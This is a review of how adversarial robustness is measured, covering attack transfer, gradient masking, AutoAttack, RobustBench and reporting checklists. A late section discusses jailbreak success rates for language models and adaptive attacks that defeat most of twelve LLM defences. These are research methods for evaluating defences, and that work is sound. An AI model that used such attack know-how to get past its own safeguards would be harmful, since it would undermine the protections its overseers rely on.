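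If networks share features because they share data, attacks should also transfer between architectures. They do, but the success rate varies widely even among transformers. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports that a standard attack built on four convolutional networks at once fooled those four at least 99.4% of the time, but its success rate was 32.2% on ViT, 52.6% on PiT, 65.3% on Swin and 67.5% on Visformer. An experiment with only one of these transformers could have found weak or strong transfer, depending on which one was chosen.

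How the source model was trained can matter even more. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) used four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet images with a method designed to transfer well, at a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

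| Source | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Attacks made on adversarially trained sources did more damage to both kinds of target. This may be because these networks depend less on the peculiarities of their own weights, so an attack on one of them has to alter patterns that other networks also use. An evaluator who tested the adversarially trained targets only with attacks from ordinary sources would have measured 48.1% accuracy, even though attacks from other sources could lower it to 13.2% (first column).

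The table is less suitable for comparing the two kinds of target. It gives plain accuracy, which is lowered by errors that a target would make without any attack, and adversarial training usually makes those errors more common. The perturbation budget is also four times the usual one for ImageNet.

Awad and colleagues call the effect independent of architecture. They trained 36 architectures, but their transfer test used only one transformer as a source and one as a target. When both models had adversarial training, accuracy was 12.0% for the single pair in which a transformer attacked a transformer, and averaged 9.0% over the 21 pairs of convolutional networks. Based on these figures and the overall average, accuracy for the ten pairs that combine a transformer with a convolutional network works out to about 22%. Attacks therefore transferred less well between the families than within them,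 though still strongly.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, found a similar difference on CIFAR-10. They created altered images using a ResNet-18 that they had trained against the attack, then tested them on four other ResNet-18s and four vision transformers. The images lowered the ResNets' accuracy by 39 to 56 percentage points and the transformers' by 25 to 40.

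They also counted how many of the source's errors each target repeated. The ResNets repeated 82% to 91% and the transformers 73% to 81%. The targets got about half of all the altered images wrong, so they would have repeated about half of the source's errors by chance. Subtracting each target's overall error rate leaves an average excess of about 35 percentage points for the ResNets and 31 for the transformers, a much smaller difference between the families than in the raw percentages. The counts also include images that the networks misclassified without an attack, which make up perhaps 30% of the source's errors.

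The wrong classes the models chose are better evidence of a shared weakness. When a ResNet misclassified an image the source model also got wrong, it chose a different wrong class from the source in 37% to 48% of cases, compared with 54% to 57% for the transformers. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits weaknesses shared most strongly within the ResNet family. However, their ResNets all had the same 18-layer design and differed only in training settings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attack would transfer equally well to a ResNet of another depth.

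### One source network and a claim about every classifier

The title of Hsain and colleagues' paper says that adversarial vulnerability "transcends computational paradigms". Their evidence is that attacks made on VGG16 with CIFAR-10 images transfer to classifiers based on edge histograms (HOG).

Their more detailed results show how much the outcome depends on the set-up. FGSM at 4/255 removed 34.8% of the linear classifier's original accuracy. The loss was 27.4% when the histograms evened out contrast over larger blocks of the image, and 57% with the original blocks and a budget of 8/255. Hsain and colleagues trained each version once, so the difference between 34.8% and 27.4% could partly be chance, though the effect of doubling the budget is much larger.

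FGSM transferred better than PGD, although PGD was stronger on VGG16 itself, as usual, with accuracy of about 18% under FGSM and 1% under PGD. Hsain and colleagues suggest that PGD's extra steps adapt the perturbation to details of VGG16 that other classifiers don't share. Mamede and colleagues' results are consistent with this: the attack that had to work under rotations and shifts transferred better on average than AutoAttack. But with only one source model, we can't tell whether PGD transfers poorly in general or only from this VGG16.

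Hsain and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend testing on ImageNet and other sources. Their evidence supports the claim that classifiers using hand-designed features can be vulnerable to attacks designed against a neural network, which is much narrower than the claim in their title.

A second source would have taken little extra work, because they had already trained an AlexNet as a target. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) includes such a check. It uses three very different sources (a set of decision trees, a small neural network and logistic regression, which is a linear model) to attack language models that classify internet traffic. It reports average success rates of 50.1% with the trees and 50.5% with logistic regression, across eight combinations of model and data from five datasets. As the paper says, these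 similar rates don't prove a mechanism, but they make it less likely that the transfer was peculiar to one source.

### Models of reactor cooling

In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to replace a slow simulation of a heat exchanger, of a kind studied for advanced nuclear reactors. Engineers call such a network a surrogate, but here it is the model under attack. Each network receives 102 numbers: the coolant's speed and temperature at the inlet, and the heat entering at 100 points along the wall. It predicts pressure and velocity at 3,977 points, so the task involves no images or classes.

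The attacker changes a few of the inputs, keeping each new value within one standard deviation of its average in the training data. The attack succeeds if the prediction moves by more than 30%. Roy and colleagues used a search that needs no gradients and tested four architectures, all trained on the same data with the same recipe and all with normal errors of about 1.3% to 1.5%. They then tried attacks on one architecture against the others:

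| Source of the attack | Success on the source itself | Success on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| S-DeepONet | 83.0% | 2.1% to 6.4% |
| MIMONet | 12.5% | 12.5% to 25.0% |
| POD-DeepONet | 11.8% | 5.9% to 11.8% |
| NOMAD | 9.1% | 9.1% to 36.4% |

Attacks designed against S-DeepONet worked 83% of the time on that model and 2% to 6% of the time on the others. A plausible reason, given in the paper, is that S-DeepONet reads the wall values in order, and the last few have a large effect on its whole prediction. The attack mostly chose those inputs, and its choices across the wall inputs had a correlation of 0.99 with the network's measured sensitivity.

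Roy and colleagues describe how concentrated this sensitivity is with one number. If sᵢ is the size of the output's response to a small change in input i, the effective number of sensitive inputs is:

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀₂)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₀₂²)

This measure of how many inputs matter equals 1 if only one does and 102 if all matter equally. It was about 4 for S-DeepONet, 32 for MIMONet and NOMAD, and 1 for POD-DeepONet. An attack aimed at S-DeepONet's few sensitive inputs would do less to a network that is sensitive to different inputs. A stricter test would replace the part of S-DeepONet that reads the values in order and leave the rest unchanged.

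The other rows of the table are hard to interpret. According to the paper, every attack in the table had already succeeded on its source model, yet only 12.5% of MIMONet's attacks worked when tried on MIMONet again. The samples also seem to be very small. The percentages fit 8 attacks from MIMONet, 11 from NOMAD, 17 from POD-DeepONet and 47 from S-DeepONet, so NOMAD's 36.4% on S-DeepONet would be 4 out of 11. The paper says that these attacks change one input, but the four counts exactly match the successes it reports elsewhere for attacks on three inputs. The finding that attacks are specific to one architecture depends almost entirely on the S-DeepONet row, which has the largest sample and a gap too wide to be chance.

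Roy and colleagues judge an attack's success by comparing the new prediction with the old one, but an accurate simulation would also change its prediction if someone gave it a false coolant speed. Pressure losses often grow roughly with the square of the speed, so raising the inlet speed from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second, which the rules allow, could increase them by about 40%. When the attack could change only one input, every successful attack on three of the architectures changed the inlet speed or temperature. In some of these cases, the network may have responded correctly to a false reading.

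Despite these problems, the S-DeepONet row is good evidence against the claim that attacks transfer between any networks trained on the same data. One counterexample is enough to refute such a claim, even if it comes from an unusual task. The row doesn't show how often attacks transfer between image classifiers, where Awad and colleagues found strong transfer even between model families.

Low transfer also does not show that the other architectures are safe. When attacks were designed for those architectures and allowed to change ten inputs, they succeeded 36.1% of the time on MIMONet, 62.3% on NOMAD and 29.6% on POD-DeepONet. Roy and colleagues suggest combining different architectures as a defence, because an attack on one is unlikely to fool the rest. That might stop an attacker who knows about only one of the networks, but an attacker who can query the combined system can run the same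 search against all of them at once. They did not test that case.

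## Re-evaluations and benchmarks: how the attack and the scoring change the result

Two robustness figures can differ because the networks differ or because the measurement methods do. Croce and colleagues give an example in the instructions for their RobustBench software. They attack a published CIFAR-10 network on the same 50 test images at a budget of 8/255. Ordinary PGD leaves it with 58% accuracy. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size lowers this to 54%, and adding another version with a different loss lowers it to 52%. On the full test set, under a stronger set of attacks, the same network scores 59.53%, so these 50 images must be harder for it than average. With so few images, the margin of error is about 14 points either way.

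### Gradient masking

PGD can also fail completely against a network that isn't robust, if gradient masking leaves it with gradients that are zero, random or wrong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can cause this:

- Shattered gradients: some step in the defence has no usable derivative. Rounding pixel values, for example, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere.
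- Stochastic gradients: the defence changes the image or the network at random before each classification. A gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients: the defence passes the image through a long chain of computations. The gradient is a product with one factor per step, and 50 factors of 0.5 multiply to about 10⁻¹⁵.

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

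- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack without gradients succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Trying 100,000 or more random changes turns up adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the attack's success rate.
- An attack with no budget at all still fails on some images, although it could turn any image into any other.

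The signs all come from comparing attacks on one network, so checking for them doesn't require a second dataset or architecture. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may miss some cases.

### Defences that failed a second test

Athalye and colleagues re-tested the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly, within the threat models that the original papers had set.

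| Defence | Dataset and budget | Accuracy when re-tested |
|---|---|---|
| Recoding pixel values in steps (thermometer encoding) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Switching off units at random | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Resizing and padding images at random | ImageNet, L-infinity 0.031 | 0% |
| Transforming images before classification | ImageNet, L2 0.005 | 0% |
| Detecting unusual local geometry | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 5% |
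| Moving images toward likelier ones (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 9% |
| Rebuilding images with a generator (Defense-GAN) | MNIST, L2 0.005 | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.015 | 15% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 47% |

The L2 budgets here are averages per pixel, so they look much smaller than the usual budgets. Some of the papers combined their defence with adversarial training, but the table gives results for the defence alone.

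The last two rows are the defences that didn't rely on masking, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't push accuracy below what either paper claimed. The cascade adversarial training paper had used a strong attack and reported only 16% accuracy, at a budget where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%. By the published figures, this properly tested defence would have looked worse than several whose accuracy was really zero.

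Because the nine papers were all the eligible ones at a major conference, seven out of nine is fair evidence of how common the problem was in 2018. The problem persisted after it became known. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences from leading conferences. By then Carlini and colleagues had published guidelines for evaluation, and the designers of all thirteen had tried adaptive attacks. These thirteen were a selection, so they don't show what share of all defences would fail, but they do show that a paper can include an adaptive attack and still badly overestimate a defence's robustness.

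### AutoAttack

One response was to standardise the test. AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order:

1. PGD with automatic step sizes and the usual loss, cross-entropy.
2. The same method with a loss that ignores the scale of the network's outputs.
3. A targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network.
4. Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

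Each attack gets only the images that survived the ones before it, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

The different loss in step 2 deals with a simple form of masking. A network gives each class a score and picks the highest. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no decision, but a score of 10,000 against 8,000 makes the network so confident that the computer rounds the cross-entropy loss and its gradient to zero. The replacement loss is:

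−(score of true class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the true class scores 10 and the next two highest scores are 8 and 3, this is −2/7, and multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change it.

A team testing its own defence has little reason to keep adjusting an attack that is failing. AutoAttack's fixed settings help because nobody has to choose the number of steps, the step size or the number of restarts. Croce and colleagues report that it gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers for almost all the models they tested. But with the same settings, AutoAttack may come very close to the worst case for one network and fall far short of it for another.

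K-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer, is such a case. The original paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and most of the later drop came from Square Attack, the one attack in the set that doesn't use gradients, which is one of the five warning signs. When Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient-based attacks have finished.

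How evaluators combine the results of several attacks also changes the score. Suppose one attack fools 40% of the images and another fools a different 30%. Accuracy averages 65% across the two attacks, but only 30% of the images withstand both. Croce and colleagues mention this kind of averaging as a shortcoming of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

### RobustBench: rules and leading scores

RobustBench excludes defences whose gradients are generally zero, those that classify with any randomness, and those that solve an optimisation problem for each image before answering. Thermometer encoding, for instance, breaks the rule on gradients. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences, unless they come with a proof of robustness, often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They acknowledge that the exclusions could bias the ranking, and say they will lift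 the restrictions if someone finds a reliable standard test for these designs.

Each entry also needs a public paper and the trained weights, so the maintainers can run the evaluation themselves. They temporarily accept some entries without weights but mark them as unverified.

These were the leading models in April and May 2026:

| Dataset and threat model | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
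|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The top CIFAR models are convolutional and the top ImageNet model is a transformer, but the models also differ in training recipe, so the rankings don't isolate the effect of architecture. Small gaps between entries mean little. The top two ImageNet models both use Swin-L and are 0.12 points apart, or six of the 5,000 test images.

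Adversarial training has held up well. RobustBench lists Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network at 44.04% robust accuracy, less than two points below the 45.8% they measured with 20 steps of PGD. Four other published defences listed there score below 2%, although their clean accuracy is around 90%.

Croce and colleagues also tested whether robustness on CIFAR-10 carried over to related datasets with the same ten classes, such as CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly gathered photographs. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 generally had higher robust accuracy on these datasets too. This is some evidence of external validity, but the models they had collected at the time were all ResNets or WideResNets, and the new images were very similar to CIFAR-10's.

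### Why leaderboards also need adaptive attacks

AutoAttack can still rank models in the wrong order. MeanSparse, a defence from 2024, adds a step that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. Another defence adds a block that behaves like a differential equation. The next table compares each defended network with the one it was built from, using figures from the CIFAR-10 list and RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list.

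| Defence and dataset | Original network, AutoAttack | Defended network, AutoAttack | Defended network, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (another network) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential equation, CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Under AutoAttack, every defended network beat its original by between 1 and 5 points. Under attacks designed around the defence, every defended network did worse than its original had under AutoAttack. The 75.28% in the top row put this model first in Bunzel's survey. RobustBench ranks by the lowest known figure, so it places the model second, behind the network it was meant to improve.

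For MeanSparse, the evaluators replaced the gradients that the added step had made unusable with usable ones. For the differential equation defense, they attacked the original network, which makes up most of the defended one, and transferred the resulting adversarial examples to the defended network.

MeanSparse seemed to work on three networks and two datasets, which is decent replication by the standards of this field. The measurement was wrong in the same direction each time, so the results were consistent but all misleading. Testing on more datasets and architectures would not have solved this problem.

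RobustBench does not use adaptive attacks for every evaluation because they take a great deal of time and, by definition, nobody can standardise them. Two teams with different skills would get different figures for the same defence. Its lists therefore show the AutoAttack score, which is comparable between models, next to the lowest score anyone has found, which is a tighter upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

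### Measuring the quality of an attack

Maura Pintor and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), proposed automatic checks for whether a high score comes from a poor attack. The checks examine the attack's run, for instance whether it had gradients to follow, whether it stopped while the loss was still rising, and whether it found an adversarial example but returned a later image that the network classified correctly.

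A benchmark called AttackBench scores attacks against one another. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the network instead of searching within a fixed budget. One run on each image is then enough to draw the whole curve of accuracy against budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, explain the scoring and build on it. For every image, AttackBench takes the smallest change that any attack in its collection found. These give the lowest curve, called the frontier, and an attack's score is:

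(C·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (C·ε₀ − area under the frontier)

C is clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Suppose C is 0.9, ε₀ is 10, the area under the frontier is 3 and the area under the attack's curve is 3.6. C × ε₀ is 9, so the attack scores (9 − 3.6)/(9 − 3), or 0.9. A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best in the collection on every image, though every attack in the collection might have missed the true minimum.

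Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks, choosing the combination on 17 robust models and testing it on 13 others. Over the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, their largest combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test models under L2 and 10 under L-infinity. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so they ran it at ten budgets and joined the points, which may account for part of the difference.

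At its usual budgets, AutoAttack was stronger than the combination of gradient-based attacks on 8 of the 13 models under L-infinity, with an average advantage of 0.2 points over all 13. Under L2 it was never stronger, and it left one ImageNet model with 20.3% accuracy, compared with 15.5% under the combination. AutoAttack therefore looks close to the best available gradient-based test for L-infinity, the threat model most papers use, but less reliable for L2 attacks on ImageNet. Neither result applies to defences that mask gradients, because every attack in the combination uses gradients.

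Scionis and colleagues argue that an attack that uses little compute is sometimes enough to show that a new defence is less robust than an old one. If the new defence already scores lower after 4,000 queries per image (forward or backward passes through the network), more queries can only lower its score further, so there is no point in continuing. Their conclusion holds only if the old defence's score is close to its true value, because a better attack might lower that score too.

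### Rankings at other budgets and norms

When models are compared at a single perturbation budget, the choice of budget can determine which one ranks first. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models with AutoAttack at ten L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places across those budgets. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

The number of ranking changes probably makes the problem look worse than it is, especially for someone who cares about budgets near 8/255. At very small budgets the ranking mostly reflects clean accuracy, and at very large ones almost every model's accuracy is near zero. Under L-infinity, only one pair of models reversed order above the usual budget.

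The choice of norm made a larger difference. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first over the whole L-infinity curve ranked 13th, 14th and 16th under the L0, L1 and L2 norms. The comparison also included two ResNet-18 networks from the same paper, one trained against L-infinity attacks and the other against L2 attacks. The L-infinity-trained network ranked 9th under L-infinity and 13th under L2, while the L2-trained network ranked 12th under L-infinity and 1st under L2, so which of the two is more robust depends on the norm.

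To rank models without picking an arbitrary budget, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area under the best curve that any combination of the models achieves. The scores therefore depend on which models are in the collection, and adding one can change every model's score.

### Looking inside the attack

Some researchers look for evidence of robustness in how an attack progresses, as well as in its outcome. Durgule recorded every PGD step on 3,000 correctly classified images for each of three networks: the two adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST networks described earlier and one with ordinary training. For the networks trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, average loss rose similarly and ended at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differ by about 60 percentage points. Durgule concludes that networks with similar loss curves can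 differ greatly in robustness, and that the number of steps before each image is misclassified is a better guide.

The comparison doesn't support this because it mixes two attack budgets. The loss curves, which were similar, come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies were also similar, at 72.98% and 75.26%. A fair test would compare the loss curves at 0.2, which Durgule recorded but did not present.

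Durgule measured how closely the gradient's direction agreed from one step to the next, where 1 is perfect agreement. Early in the attack, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The network with the less consistent gradients was more robust at the larger budget, although erratic gradients can be a sign of masking. If the PGD figures are roughly right, this result from one small architecture and one dataset is enough to show that steady gradients aren't necessary for robustness.

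### An audit with planted examples

An average can hide images that are unusually easy to attack. Jung and Szyller tried to expose such weak points by planting examples, which they call canaries, in the training data:

1. Use a reference network to find the 1% of training images that seem closest to being misclassified.
2. Replace each one's label with the most likely wrong class.
3. Train a network with the defence on the altered dataset.
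4. Keep the planted images that the network now gives the wrong label.
5. Attack these images within the usual budget, trying to bring back the original label.

With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a conventional attack succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images, while the audit recovered the original label for 91.10% of planted images.

These percentages measure different things. An ordinary attack makes a correct network wrong, whereas the audit's attack makes a wrong network right. It undoes a label that the network had to memorise against the evidence of all the similar images around it, which ought to be easier. Jung and Szyller's own variations suggest that this matters. For TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, the audit succeeded on 64.29% of planted images, compared with 38.65% for a conventional attack. When they picked the images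 and wrong labels at random, it still succeeded on 52.27%. So around half of the gap seems to come from the relabelling itself and not from having found especially weak images. (The network learned only 17.6% of the random labels, so that comparison is rough.)

They repeated the audit in four more settings, each time changing either the dataset or the architecture, but not both. MART is a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images. Each figure in the table below is the share of learned planted images whose original label came back.

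| Dataset and architecture | Adversarial training | MART | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 91.1% | 88.6% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10, EfficientNet | 93.1% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-S | 63.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 92.2% | 65.1% | 74.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 87.0% | 91.7% | 96.4% |

The audit succeeded more often than a conventional attack in every setting, but the ranking of the three defences changed. TRADES looks much the safest with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the least safe with EfficientNet on the same images, so a study of ResNet-18 alone would have reached a conclusion about the defences that the EfficientNet results reverse. The ImageNet row is the weakest evidence, because those networks learned only 2% to 15% of the planted labels.

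In the audit, none of the attacks on two defences with guarantees succeeded inside a certified region. The certified regions were much smaller for planted images, though. With randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, the average certified L2 distance was 0.061 for planted images and 0.449 for ordinary ones.

### Attack success rates for language models

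For language models, the usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. A higher rate means a less robust model, the reverse of the image figures. The rate also has no equivalent of ε, because there is no agreed measure of how far a prompt may depart from an ordinary one. It depends on which requests the evaluators chose, how many tries they allowed for each, and who or what judged the answers.

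The number of tries can matter more than the difference between models. If each try has probability p of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try succeeds independently with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one success is 40% after ten tries and over 99% after a hundred. One paper could therefore report a 5% success rate and another 40% for the same model and attack, because the first scored a single try and the second scored ten.

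Converting one figure into the other with this formula is unreliable, because 5% is usually an average over requests. If the attack always works on one request in twenty and never on the rest, the success rate is 5% after one try and still 5% after ten. If half the requests have a 10% chance and the other half none, ten tries give about 33%. When tries are independent, an average of 5% can produce at most 40% after ten tries, and only if every request is equally vulnerable. Tries may not be independent, though. A model set to always give its most likely answer will mostly repeat itself, so sending the same prompt again adds little.

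Evaluators often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and its false positives add up over repeated tries. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers and the model under attack never complies, the true success rate is zero. The reported rate is 3% after one try and 26% after ten, assuming the mistakes are independent and one flagged answer counts as a success. A judge that misses harmful answers lowers the reported rate. Two papers that use different judges can therefore report different success rates for the same model, even with identical prompts and answers.

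The choice of requests also affects the attack success rate. If a set contains mostly mild requests that many models would answer anyway, the rate will be high largely regardless of the attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova et al., 2025) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare different quantities or use measurements that don't capture what they are meant to. It concludes that such comparisons often fail to show that one system is safer or one attack more effective.

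Adaptive attacks matter as much for language models as they did for images. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve language-model defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

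## What to report so that results can be compared

Readers can compare two robustness figures only if they know how the researchers obtained each one. The best-known guide to what a paper should state is the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Carlini and colleagues published it in February 2019, after other researchers had found faults in the evaluations of most proposed defences.

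### The 2019 checklist

The checklist has 25 main items. Nine concern severe flaws, nine concern common pitfalls, and seven apply only in special cases. Carlini and colleagues included each one because they knew of several broken evaluations that it would have exposed.

They ask for a precise description of what the attacker may do (the threat model) because without one, a robustness claim is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. The threat model also determines what counts as breaking a defence. If a paper claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a small L-infinity perturbation breaks the claim only if the perturbation's L2 norm is also at most 1.5. The defender may keep some information secret, provided it is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from the model's outputs. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image qualify, but a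 fixed random vector added to every output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by comparing the expected output with the observed one.

The attacks must be adaptive, because researchers developed existing attacks against earlier defences and a new defence may stop them by accident. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some detectors failed even against it. They now regret not making this explicit and discourage others from citing their paper to justify this weak threat model.

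Papers should report clean accuracy because a defence that lowers it may not be worth using if attacks are rare. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the resulting network was 45.8% accurate under attack. If the ordinary network fails on every attacked image and all errors are equally bad, adversarial training reduces total errors only when more than about 15% of inputs are attacks. For a defence that rejects suspicious images, researchers should also report how much each rejection threshold lowers clean accuracy.

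A curve of accuracy against perturbation budget lets readers compare papers that emphasise different budgets. It also exposes a faulty attack when it shows an impossible result. On MNIST, for example, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with another label is less than 9, so no model can have a median distance to an adversarial example above 9.

To check that an attack has converged, evaluators double the number of steps and see whether it succeeds more often. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, white-box attacks on photographs generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but some cases have needed a million. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

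When evaluators run several attacks, they should combine the results image by image. Let s(a, x) be 1 if the model classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. The figure to report is the first of these, not the second:

average over x of [ minimum over a of s(a, x) ]

minimum over a of [ average over x of s(a, x) ]

The second figure is too high whenever different attacks fool different images. In practice the two are often close, but reporting the first also avoids the unhelpful conclusion that defence A is better against one attack and defence B against another.

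Researchers should list every attack setting, such as the number of steps, and explain how they chose each one, because the settings can change the attack's success rate by a factor of ten. They should also release their code and the exact model they tested. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the ICLR defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

The first item on Carlini and colleagues' checklist is "Do not mindlessly follow this list", and they call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence could satisfy all of them, and Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training didn't satisfy them all even though it was among the strongest defences of the time. An evaluator still has to think about how the particular defence might fail, which no general list can cover.

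### What the checklist leaves out

More than half of the items check whether the attack was strong enough. Examples include trying a gradient-free attack, testing at least 10,000 random changes per image, attacking the same network with the defence removed, and trying any new attack on a deliberately weak model. This emphasis mainly protects internal validity, which suits papers that propose defences because their usual mistake was an inflated score.

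Two items concern generality. Researchers who propose a general-purpose defence should test it outside its main threat model, for instance on rotated or noisy images. They should also say whether the defence applies only to images and, if it doesn't, briefly consider another domain such as audio. No item requires a second architecture or a second image dataset. The item on transfer involves a second network only as a source of attacks on the defended one. A later revision adds advice about random restarts and tracking the attack's loss, but still has nothing on architectures or datasets. The omission is a little surprising, since two years earlier Carlini and Wagner had recommended testing on more than MNIST.

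A defence could therefore satisfy the whole checklist on MNIST alone. Ding and colleagues' network for rounded digits even had a proof of robustness, but that result depends on pixel values that photographs don't have.

The checklist is also poorly suited to papers that explain why networks are vulnerable. Such a paper may not propose a defence, so its main risk is a wrong claim about the cause or about how widely the cause applies.

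### Other standards and statements of scope

General checklists for machine learning papers cover scope better, but they barely cover attacks. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, rejects submissions that lack its checklist of 16 questions. The first question is whether the claims match the results "in terms of how much the results can be expected to generalize", wording already used in NeurIPS (2022). The second is about limitations, and under its guidelines authors should reflect on the scope of their claims if they tested only a few datasets or did only a few runs. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for computational linguistics conferences, also includes testing on only a few languages.

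NeurIPS also asks authors to state which source of variation their error bars capture, such as the starting weights or the split between training and test data. An error bar from 25 seeds on CIFAR-10 meets this requirement if the authors label it correctly. As the variance formula showed, such a bar doesn't measure differences between datasets, but the label lets readers see that these are left out.

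Sayash Kapoor and colleagues go further in *REFORMS* (2024), a set of 32 questions for scientific studies that use machine learning. Researchers who answer them state which population their claim is about and why they chose it, give their evidence of external validity, and name contexts in which they don't expect the findings to hold.

The psychology paper *Constraints on Generality* (2017), by Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay, proposed that every empirical paper include a statement of the people, materials and procedures to which its authors expect the result to apply. For a robustness experiment, the materials would be the dataset, and the procedures would be the training recipe and the attack. The statement makes later failures easier to interpret, because a defence's failure on new data shows that its designers were wrong only if they had said it would work on that data.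 A failure on data they had excluded confirms the limit they stated.

Authors can abuse a statement of scope by making it so narrow that nothing could prove them wrong. "This result holds for this network on these 10,000 images" is safe but of little use to anyone else. A better statement covers some untested cases and gives a reason to expect the result there, such as a mechanism that should work the same way.

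The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. According to the summary *Adversarial Machine Learning (NIST)*, it sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's objective and the attacker's knowledge. Shared terms make threat models easier to compare, but a taxonomy doesn't set how many datasets an experiment needs. The international standard ISO/IEC 24029 covers how to assess neural networks' robustness. Its first part gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Its second part covers formal methods, which prove that a given network has some property for a defined set of inputs. Such a proof applies only to that trained network.

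### What papers test and report

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Daniel Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper had at least three. The most common was sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real problem well, which was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. More than half had an unsuitable threat model or an evaluation confined to the laboratory. The papers covered many uses of machine learning in security, such as detecting malware, so these figures don't show how common the mistakes are in robustness research specifically.

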